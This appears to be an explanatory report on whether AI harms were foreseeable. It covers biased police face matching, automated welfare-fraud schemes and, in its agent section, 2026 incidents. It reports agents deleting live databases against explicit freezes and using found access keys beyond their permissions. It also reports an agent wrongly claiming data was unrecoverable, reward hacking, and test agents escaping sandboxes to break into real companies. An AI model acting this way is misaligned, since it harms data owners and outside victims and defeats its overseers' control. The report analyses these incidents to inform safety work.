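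In 2019, Grother and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested how false match rates differ between demographic groups. They ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On high-quality photographs, most algorithms had their highest false match rates among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and their lowest among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters. Women had more false matches than men. But for some of the most accurate search algorithms, the researchers detected no difference in false matches between groups.

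Accuracy has since improved. In 2024, one of NEC's algorithms missed 0.15% of people who were in the database, when set so that one in 1,000 searches for people not in it gave a false match, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). However, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* says false match rates can still differ between groups even when the photographs are perfect, because some algorithms give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from certain groups.

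The algorithm police buy and the threshold they set affect how often face searches return false matches, and for whom. British forces search more than 19 million custody photographs. When the National Physical Laboratory tested their system at a low threshold, searches gave false matches for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people, 5.5% of Black people and 9.9% of Black women, according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database.

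Police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024, DESIblitz reports. They ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces had complained of getting fewer potential suspects. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, according to Briefly's summary of their story, which has the same title. Some of the lost candidates were presumably guilty, so the higher threshold had a real drawback. But the police knew about the bias and withdrew a precaution that worked, without telling the data-protection regulator, the ICO. The ICO called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office says it has since bought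 a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 someone stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. The police sent a blurry still from the shop's video to the Michigan State Police, whose software compared it with 49 million photographs and returned 243 candidates. An examiner chose the ninth, an expired driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) both report this choice.

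A detective then put Williams's picture in a photo lineup. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a security contractor who had not been in the shop that day and had only watched the same video picked him out. The ACLU, which represented Williams, says the detective left information like this out of the warrant application. In January 2020 police arrested Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for 30 hours. It was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest based on a false face match.

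The search result carried a warning at the top, in bold capitals, that the match was an investigative lead and not probable cause for an arrest, PBS reports. The warning was specific, and it reached the people handling the case. Detroit's police chief later called the detective's work "clearly sloppy", according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024).

Published warnings had also come early. In 2016 researchers at Georgetown University warned that police face searches were largely unregulated and would probably misidentify Black people more often. In 2018 NIST reported that for at least 10% of images, including poor ones, a true match could look no more certain than a false one, so a person would have to judge. An affidavit published by NACDL (2019), an association of defence lawyers, warned that searches might be less reliable for people with very dark skin, but mainly because they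 would miss true matches rather than return false ones. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) summarised a large NIST test that, a month before the arrest, linked higher rates of false matches for Black women to possible false accusations.

The vendors were less able than Detroit to prevent this arrest, but they share some of the blame. DataWorks Plus supplied the search software, which used algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing, according to Criminal Legal News. A DataWorks manager told *The New York Times* in 2020 that the company did not formally measure the accuracy or bias of such systems, which a company selling them to police should do. Detroit, as the deployer, decided what officers could do with a match. The ACLU says the city had no policy on face recognition at the time, while the police say that general policies on identification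 and arrests applied, according to WXYZ.

### The Detroit settlement and later arrests

The policy Detroit wrote after the Williams arrest didn't prevent another wrongful arrest. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face search and a photo lineup. She was eight months pregnant, but the victim had not described the carjacker as pregnant.

In June 2024 the city agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and change its rules (White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, covered the settlement). Under the agreement, set out in ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024), Detroit police:

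- may not hold a lineup unless independent evidence links the suspect to the crime
- may not seek a warrant on a face match and a lineup alone, and need two supervisors to approve the application
- must record the quality of the picture, and how many other photographs of the suspect the search failed to return
- must give these records to prosecutors if they charge anyone
- must audit every case since 2017 in which they used a face search to obtain a warrant

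If the software returns one old picture of somebody but none of their newer ones, the resemblance is probably a coincidence. A federal court can enforce the agreement until 2028.

Police elsewhere have continued to make the same mistake. By June 2026, the United States had more than a dozen known wrongful arrests, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. The real number is probably higher, since a suspect may never learn that police used a face search. A Tennessee woman spent about six months in jail after a false match by police in North Dakota, and is now suing (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). In Jacksonville, Florida, a wrongful arrest cost a 38-year-old father $45,000 and led a court to separate him from his daughter (Payne, 2026, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his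 freedom*).

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against a detective over his 2024 arrest for cheque fraud to proceed. Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The complaint says the police department's policy allowed officers to use face recognition matches only as leads. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the judge has not yet decided whether the detective broke the law. But the judge refused for now to grant him qualified immunity, which protects American officials unless they violated clearly established law.

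### Michigan's fraud software

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. It used fixed rules rather than a learned model. One rule spread a worker's pay evenly over three months, so someone who lost a job halfway through could appear to be hiding earnings.

MiDAS then sent the claimant an online questionnaire, often to an account the claimant no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within 10 days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. The state demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

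The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in August 2015, four months after claimants sued. It later reviewed the cases and found that 85% of 40,195 automatic fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of 22,589 findings in which an official had played some part. In total, about 44,000 findings were false. Michigan refunded about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

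This was foreseeable without research on AI, because a quarterly total doesn't show which weeks someone worked, and a person who doesn't answer a message may not have seen it.

### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale with its Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and also used no learned model. The scheme divided the annual income in a person's tax record by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight while on benefits.

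Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The annual total is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Averaging makes it look as if the student hid A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, so they receive a demand for money they don't owe. The method works for people with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because their income varies.

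Before Robodebt, officials asked employers for details when records disagreed. The scheme instead required recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from as far back as 2010. The government wrongly took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023), or about A$2,000 each on average.

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had identified the legal problem before the scheme started.

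| Date | Warning | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation" | The commission found no evidence that the department passed this on at the time to Human Services, which was designing the scheme |
| February 2015 | A briefing told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, that the law would need to change | The proposal that went to cabinet said no new law was needed |
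| From March 2017 | Tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt | The government did not appeal, and kept using averaging for everyone else |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice said the method was unlawful | The department left the advice in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion | The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November |

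The quotation from the 2014 advice is in LSJ, an Australian law journal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous tribunal decisions against averaging. Ignoring those rulings may have been the government's worst failure after the launch. In each one, an official body identified the exact error, and the government could have checked other debts for it. Tribunal decisions at that level were not published, so other recipients couldn't easily find out that someone had won.

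The watchdogs didn't stop the scheme either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but did not settle whether averaging was legal. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the commission criticised both the Ombudsman's office and the privacy regulator. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was harsher about the departments. In the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation. She also found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects.

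The Federal Court declared a Robodebt debt unlawful in November 2019. A 2020 settlement worth A$1.2 billion consisted mostly of refunds and cancelled debts, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

The government had a legitimate aim, since some people had been overpaid. It could have used averaging only to choose which records to check, then asked employers for the fortnightly figures before demanding money.

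### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Of the three benefit systems, only the Dutch one used a learned model. From 2013 the tax authority used it to score childcare benefit claims by risk, and one factor was whether the claimant was a Dutch citizen. Officials examined the claims with the highest scores, but the system provided no reasons for the scores.

Even an unbiased model would have exposed families to large repayment demands. Besides using the model, officials investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, and assumed that about 80% of them were cheating. The authority also applied the law so strictly that a missing signature or a small unpaid fee could force a family to repay a full year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros.

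In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. The national ombudsman criticised the authority that August. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned a month later. The data-protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

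### Is a human reviewer enough?

Human review, which police forces and benefit offices often cite as a safeguard against harm from wrong results, does help, but it was not adequate in Michigan. There, 44% of fraud findings were wrong even when an official took part, compared with 85% when none did, although the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways.

Edakoth and colleagues tested human review by asking 801 people with no special training to compare pairs of faces, including pairs that commercial software had wrongly matched. At a loose threshold, the reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches. At the strictest threshold tested, they accepted 21%, because the strangers the software still matched looked more alike. They also recognised only 67% of the true matches.

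At these rates, a reviewer checking the results of the search of 10 million photographs would accept about two of the 10 innocent candidates, and would accept the thief two times in three. About three-quarters of the people accepted would be innocent. If two reviewers had to agree, and their mistakes were independent, about half of the people accepted would still be innocent. But their mistakes would not be independent, because both would be looking at the same resemblance.

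The experiment used the hardest pairs in each range, and trained examiners would probably do better. But its photographs were far clearer than most surveillance footage, and the reviewers didn't know what the software had decided. A detective who has just received a "match" may be inclined to agree with it, as drivers come to trust Autopilot.

When face-matching software has produced a suspect, a witness who picks him from a lineup adds less evidence than it seems. Argueta and colleagues had 104 students memorise a man's face and then look for him in a lineup of six photographs. In some lineups, he was replaced by the stranger whom software ranked as most similar to him. Students wrongly picked the stranger 8% of the time when the software had searched 500 photographs, and 20% of the time when it had searched 24,000. Police databases are often thousands of times larger, so the innocent lookalikes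 they produce should be even more similar. If the witness picks the lookalike, the police count the same resemblance twice, once from the software and once from the witness.

Evidence unrelated to the face is much more powerful. Suppose police require phone or payment records that place a candidate at the scene, and that they would find such records for 80% of guilty people but only one innocent person in 1,000. Of the 11 candidates, they would keep, on average, 0.8 guilty people and 0.01 innocent ones, so about one accusation in 80 would be false. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 requires evidence of this kind before police can put someone identified by a face search in a lineup. Argueta and colleagues think such a law might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests.

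## AI agents that delete data or enter systems without permission

An AI agent can do harm directly, because it runs commands, edits files and sends messages itself, whereas a false face match usually harms someone only after an official acts on it. Attackers sometimes mislead agents with text, as in a prompt injection. But agents have also deleted databases and broken into companies' computers while working on tasks that their users or developers had set.

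### How an agent works

An agent is usually a language model connected to ordinary software that carries out its commands. The software gives the model a task and a list of the commands it can use. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to write the next command. This continues until the model writes that it has finished or the software reaches a limit.

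Suppose a theatre asks an agent to fix its booking website, which fails two of its 12 automated tests. The agent runs the tests and finds that the bookings table lacks a required column for wheelchair spaces. It tries to add the column but gets an error, because the 40,000 existing bookings have no value for it. The agent then deletes the table, including all the bookings, and creates an empty one with the right columns. It runs the tests again, all 12 pass, and it reports that the website is fixed.

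The task didn't mention the bookings. A programmer would know that the theatre needs them, but the tests don't check whether they are still there. Suppose that converting the old bookings properly has an 80% chance of passing every test, and starting with an empty table has a 99% chance. If only the tests count, deleting the bookings scores higher, 0.99 to 0.80. If each deleted booking lowered the score by a thousandth of a point, deleting all 40,000 would score 0.99 − 40, or about −39, and converting them would score much higher. But that penalty wouldn't stop an agent from overwriting the customers' phone numbers. Whoever writes the goal has to think of everything worth protecting, which includes a great many things in a company's computer system.

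Developers calculate a score like this during training to reward the model for completing tasks, often by checking whether tests pass. A deployed agent doesn't normally calculate one. Deleting a table does no harm in training because the databases are disposable, but the model may keep the habit when it works on a real database.

### What researchers had described

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a sufficiently capable system will tend to acquire resources and protect itself, because doing so helps with almost any goal. His example was a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, would "try to break into other machines". The theatre's agent would fit this description if its own login couldn't delete the table and it used an administrator's password it found in a file. But Omohundro was describing an idealised planner that nobody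 had built, and a software company that read the paper in 2008 would not have learned what to change in its products.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016 by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, was easier to act on. It described two relevant problems. A negative side effect is damage to something the goal leaves out, as when a robot told to move a box knocks over a vase in its path. Reward hacking is scoring well without doing what the designer wanted, as when a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its camera. The theatre's lost bookings are a negative side effect. If the agent had rewritten the tests so that they always passed, that would have been reward hacking.

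The paper also suggested that developers could penalise an agent for changing its surroundings, or keep it in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can affect. They could also plant weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would leave alone, and stop any agent that exploited one.

In December 2016, OpenAI published a real example of reward hacking. It had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

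In September 2024, OpenAI reported an incident much closer to the later intrusions. During a hacking test of its o1-preview model, the program the model was meant to attack had failed to start. The model got into the system running the test and obtained the answer there. OpenAI called this benign but noted that the model had found its goal impossible, gathered more resources and used them in an unexpected way.

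None of these documents mentions a deleted customer database or a break-in at another company. But OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that disclosed intrusions in July 2026, knew about the underlying problems. OpenAI had published accounts of the boat race and the o1-preview test. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had co-written the 2016 paper and the post about the boat race.

### Deleted databases

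In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent made by Replit, whose customers create software by describing what they want. On the ninth day the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,100 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent not to make any without permission. The agent then told him that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin recovered it with Replit's ordinary rollback feature.

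The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", which sounds plausible but is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. The freeze more likely failed because it existed only as text in the conversation, and no separate software enforced it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. Within days the company began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones. Most professional programmers already kept the two separate, so the precaution was available before July. Replit was also better placed than its customers to take it, since it sells to people who may not know to do so.

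Professionals can make the same mistake. In December 2025, one of Amazon's cloud services was down for 13 hours. The *Financial Times* reported two months later that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it had deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed user error, because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and said that any tool could have caused the outage. Amazon is right that the permissions were too broad, but an engineer making a small repair would seldom delete the whole environment.

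In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its recent backups in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it was working on a test system when it had trouble logging in, found an access key in an unrelated file, and used it. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The hosting company kept the backups in the same place as the data. The agent's use of the key is very similar to the theatre's agent borrowing an administrator's password.

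These accounts don't show how common such deletions are, because they come from the people affected or from the press, and nobody publishes how many tasks agents complete without damage.

### Tests that reached real companies

AI developers test how well their models can hack to find out, before release, what a criminal could do with them. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had reached the internet during such tests and broken into the computer systems of real outside organisations.

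The main victim in OpenAI's case was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in largely to reward hacking, since the agents were looking for answers to the test, and reproduces the boat race as an illustration. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible.

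Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. But some had read online that the test also checked how a model had found its answer, and many kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that check. The version OpenAI was using had no such check, so the continued attacks did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's own training may have encouraged the behaviour. The company reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved and found that complex cheating had become more frequent and that the training had reinforced it. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical".

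OpenAI had warning before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. In late May, during the training of new models, an OpenAI team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and found cases of forbidden internet access. On July 5, security staff opened an incident after heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service, but those in charge didn't know about the messages or understand their significance. They fixed the weaknesses they had found, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. By July 11, agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models.

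OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it builds into its public products. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it did this to measure the models' full hacking ability. It later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software made the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a bit optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident.

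*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for similar cases after OpenAI's disclosure. In six of them, Claude models had entered real systems belonging to three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. In the most serious case, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions.

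Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had a 96% chance of seeing none of the six, so spot checks would probably have missed the problem.

The three models involved behaved differently when there were signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and continued |
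| Claude Mythos 5 | Reasoned that the attack would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's date was in 2026 |
| An unreleased research model | Worked out that the target was real, and stopped |

Anthropic thinks the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns against drawing conclusions from three cases. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is mostly convincing, because a human tester told that every target was fictional might also attack a real one by mistake, but less so for Opus 4.7, which kept going after identifying its target as real.

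### Precautions older than AI agents

Programmers were deleting databases by accident long before AI agents existed. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted the wrong database late at night. Several of GitLab's backup systems turned out not to be working, and the company lost about six hours of data.

The standard precautions date from well before that. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the access they need for the job. Companies also keep backups away from the original data and try out changes on a separate test system. None of these precautions requires a theory about how an agent might go wrong. The theatre would have kept its bookings if it had given its agent a copy of the database to work on, or a login that couldn't delete tables. A backup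 from the night before would have limited the loss to one day's bookings.

Safeguards against these failures have drawbacks. An agent that can't change the live website can't repair it at night when the staff are asleep. Developers can require a person to approve each command, but if a task takes 200 commands and nearly all are harmless, that person will soon approve them without reading. Asking for approval only before commands that can't be undone should work better. Developers learn more from realistic security tests, and OpenAI's agents needed a way to install software to do their tasks.

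After the intrusions, both companies tightened their tests. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also trains models to stop or ask when a task is impossible. Anthropic said it would extend its monitoring of test transcripts and demand more from the contractors that run its test environments. It thinks Claude would probably not have used the internet if the instructions had made clear which systems were off limits.

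### Could anyone have foreseen the intrusions?

OpenAI's first statement called the Hugging Face break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident", and some facts support that description. OpenAI had put the agents in a sandbox, as the 2016 paper recommended, and had tested it. The agents escaped through unreported flaws in other companies' software, and the paper's example of a robot and a vase would not have helped anyone predict which software would fail. Agents with separate tasks also found their own ways to cooperate, and no person told them to attack Hugging Face.

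A developer could have prevented the intrusion without knowing which flaw the agents would use, by monitoring the tests and stopping them when an agent reached the internet. OpenAI had also seen 22 months earlier, in the o1-preview test, that a model facing an impossible hacking task might get into a system that wasn't its target. The main difference was that the earlier test had no outside victim, and an agent with internet access can easily find one. This kind of intrusion was therefore foreseeable, though its scale and sophistication may have been unprecedented.

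The signals from late May were fairly obvious warning signs, even allowing for hindsight bias. They came from training runs in which agents had got round OpenAI's limits on their internet access, which is a warning sign whatever task an agent is working on. Hindsight bias is a concern because a large developer's agents do many strange things, most of them harmless, and it's easy to pick out the important ones afterwards. OpenAI says that some early signs should have triggered a faster response, but only "with the benefit of hindsight".

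Anthropic's failure was easier to foresee because it involved an open internet connection, which security staff were already checking for decades before language models existed. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks before the tests would have helped. The database deletions were even easier to foresee. Abungu's argument that developers choose their systems' autonomy fits these cases well, since someone decided to let each agent change a live system without approval.

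### Who enters a computer when an agent acts

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered how this law applies to AI agents. The AI company Perplexity offers an agent that shops on Amazon for its users. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site, and a lower court had ordered Perplexity to comply.

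The appeals court lifted that order, reasoning that the agent "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The user who sends the agent to Amazon, not Perplexity, is therefore accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The ruling still stood after a further decision on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

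Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) suggests that the decision may give developers some protection. The decision probably helps OpenAI and Anthropic less than Perplexity, because those two companies were running the agents themselves and had no separate customer who could count as the user. Their better defence is that the law requires intent. Techdirt reports that commentators generally think hacking charges are unlikely, partly because no human decided to break in.

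Foreseeability hardly matters under a law that requires intent, since a company can foresee a break-in without intending it. It matters much more in a negligence claim, and the Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its agent does. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look at how much a developer helps its users' agents. At some point the developer could become the party that acts, but the court didn't define that point.

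A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's computer-access law. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group wants an injunction against unauthorised access, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Under the Ninth Circuit's interpretation, whether the California law applies depends on who accessed a computer or caused the access, so the group can argue that OpenAI caused the access by running the test.

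The next day a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue agents. Its chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, summed up the rule he wanted as "if you break it, you pay for it". He and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make both the developers and the operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Supporters argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). But Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

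Taken literally, Hawley's rule imposes strict liability, so Hugging Face could recover its losses without proving that OpenAI had been careless. Strict liability seems reasonable for a company testing how well its own models can hack, since the company chooses to run the test and outsiders bear the risk. Criminal penalties are harder to justify for an operator like the theatre, which might have no way of knowing that its agent could attack anyone. The Ninth Circuit similarly worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to prosecution.

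An earlier bill would stay closer to existing law on fault. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, describes the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so that people harmed by them could bring product-liability claims. A business that lost its database could then try to show that the agent's design was defective, for example because it could delete live data without asking. The business might still have trouble recovering a purely financial loss, because American product-liability law often leaves such losses to contracts, and software contracts usually limit what the developer has to pay.

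## How well harms were predicted before they happened

People judge foreseeability badly once they know what happened. An engineer who says today that chatbots were always going to invent court cases may be right, but is saying so after years of news stories about it. Dated records from before the harm don't have this problem, so they are the best evidence of how well people predicted it.

### Estimating a risk after the event

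*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiment on hindsight bias. Participants read a short account of an 1814 war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. One of the five groups knew only the background, and Fischhoff had told each of the others that a different outcome had happened, according to the essay *Hindsight bias*.

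In Fischhoff's first experiment, people who knew only the background to a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas gave a British victory, the real outcome, a 34% chance on average. People who knew the British had won gave it 57%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory, which never happened, was 21% among people who knew only the background and 38% among those who believed it had happened. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but knowing it still raised their estimates.

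FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat this work. One, with 890 participants, succeeded, and two failed. The wider evidence is stronger, since a 2004 review of 95 studies found a modest hindsight bias overall.

In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked participants to judge, as a jury might, the case of a city that could pay someone to watch a drawbridge in case it blocked a river and caused a flood. The city needed to do this only if the chance of a flood was above 10%. Of the participants who judged the risk in advance, 24% thought the precaution necessary. Others saw the same evidence but also learned that a flood had followed, and 57% of them found the city negligent. A third group also learned of the flood but was warned about hindsight bias, and 56% of them still found negligence.

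Some of this shift is reasonable, because a flood is evidence that floods are likely. Suppose the city's records fit two possibilities equally well, a 2% chance of a flood each year and a 14% chance. The best estimate is then 8%, which is below the threshold, so the city doesn't need the watcher. After a flood, the higher rate is seven times as probable as the lower one, and the best estimate rises to 12.5%. A juror who uses all the evidence correctly would now put the risk above the threshold. But the legal standard is what the city should have known before the flood, when the best estimate it could have made was 8%.

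### What developers and researchers warned about

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared the risks that developers and researchers write about with the harms in the AI Incident Database. For developers, they used the 461,181 model cards, pages that describe a model and its limits, that were on Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116 cards, or 14%, had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. In 52,983 cases, the developer had left the default template unfilled. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, had a section that described an actual risk.

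Rao and colleagues used a language model to extract 37,401 mentions of risks from these cards. They compared these mentions with 967 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which draws on 43 published frameworks, and with 869 recorded incidents.

| Kind of harm | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | about 40% together with the next row | 27% |
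| System failures and limitations | 37% | see above | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The combined 40% is what remains after subtracting the other five categories.

Developers wrote mostly about problems they could find by testing a model themselves. These warnings were useful, since bias and system failures account for about half of the recorded incidents. The biggest gap is in malicious use, which makes up 4% of developers' mentions, while fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of incidents.

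Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook malicious use. That seems fair to developers but harsh on researchers, whose 17% is not far below 22%. In 2018 and 2020, forecasters had also singled out impersonation.

Many of the developers' warnings were also too vague to act on. One card for a text-to-video model accurately listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces", but this doesn't help a bank or a platform decide what to do about fraud. Other cards were much more precise, and some gave the length of text beyond which a model would fail.

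### Why the table is not a scorecard

The percentages in the table aren't forecasts, because a developer who mentions bias on a model card isn't predicting what share of harm it will cause. Each column also adds up to 100%, so fraud's share could fall even if developers wrote more about it than before, provided their coverage of bias grew faster.

Copying also distorts the developers' column. The 37,401 mentions cover 2,863 distinct risks, an average of about 13 mentions each, so the shares partly reflect which cards other people copied most.

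The model cards also mostly describe different systems from the ones in the incidents. They cover models that anyone can download from Hugging Face, whereas the incidents include crashes of commercial cars, false face matches and failures of chatbots that companies run themselves. Many of the incidents happened years before developers wrote the cards, so the cards' warnings don't count as predictions of them.

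The incidents also come mainly from press reports, which miss most gradual harms. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers are looking ahead when they study social and economic harm, because such harm takes longer to appear. They may be right, but a database of mostly sudden events can't be used to test this.

### 499 incidents with generative AI

Malicious use was even more prominent in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), which classified 499 incidents from two public databases, all involving software that produces text, images, audio or video. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them, or about 40%. Hallucination contributed to 56, and weakness against adversarial prompts to 19. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subjects of fake pornography.

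By contrast, an earlier analysis of 639 incidents with all kinds of AI found that most harms were not malicious and that most fell on the people using the system. A developer who relied on that pattern to predict harms from generative AI would probably have expected the wrong causes and victims.

Li and colleagues attributed only six incidents to a developer's failure to anticipate a plausible use. If they are right, very few of these harms came from uses nobody had thought of. But press reports are weak evidence of what a developer had anticipated.

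Their counts also include some harms that may not have happened, because they assumed the worst when a report didn't establish whether anyone was hurt. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, they classified the case as though the decision had been a mistake.

### What companies told investors

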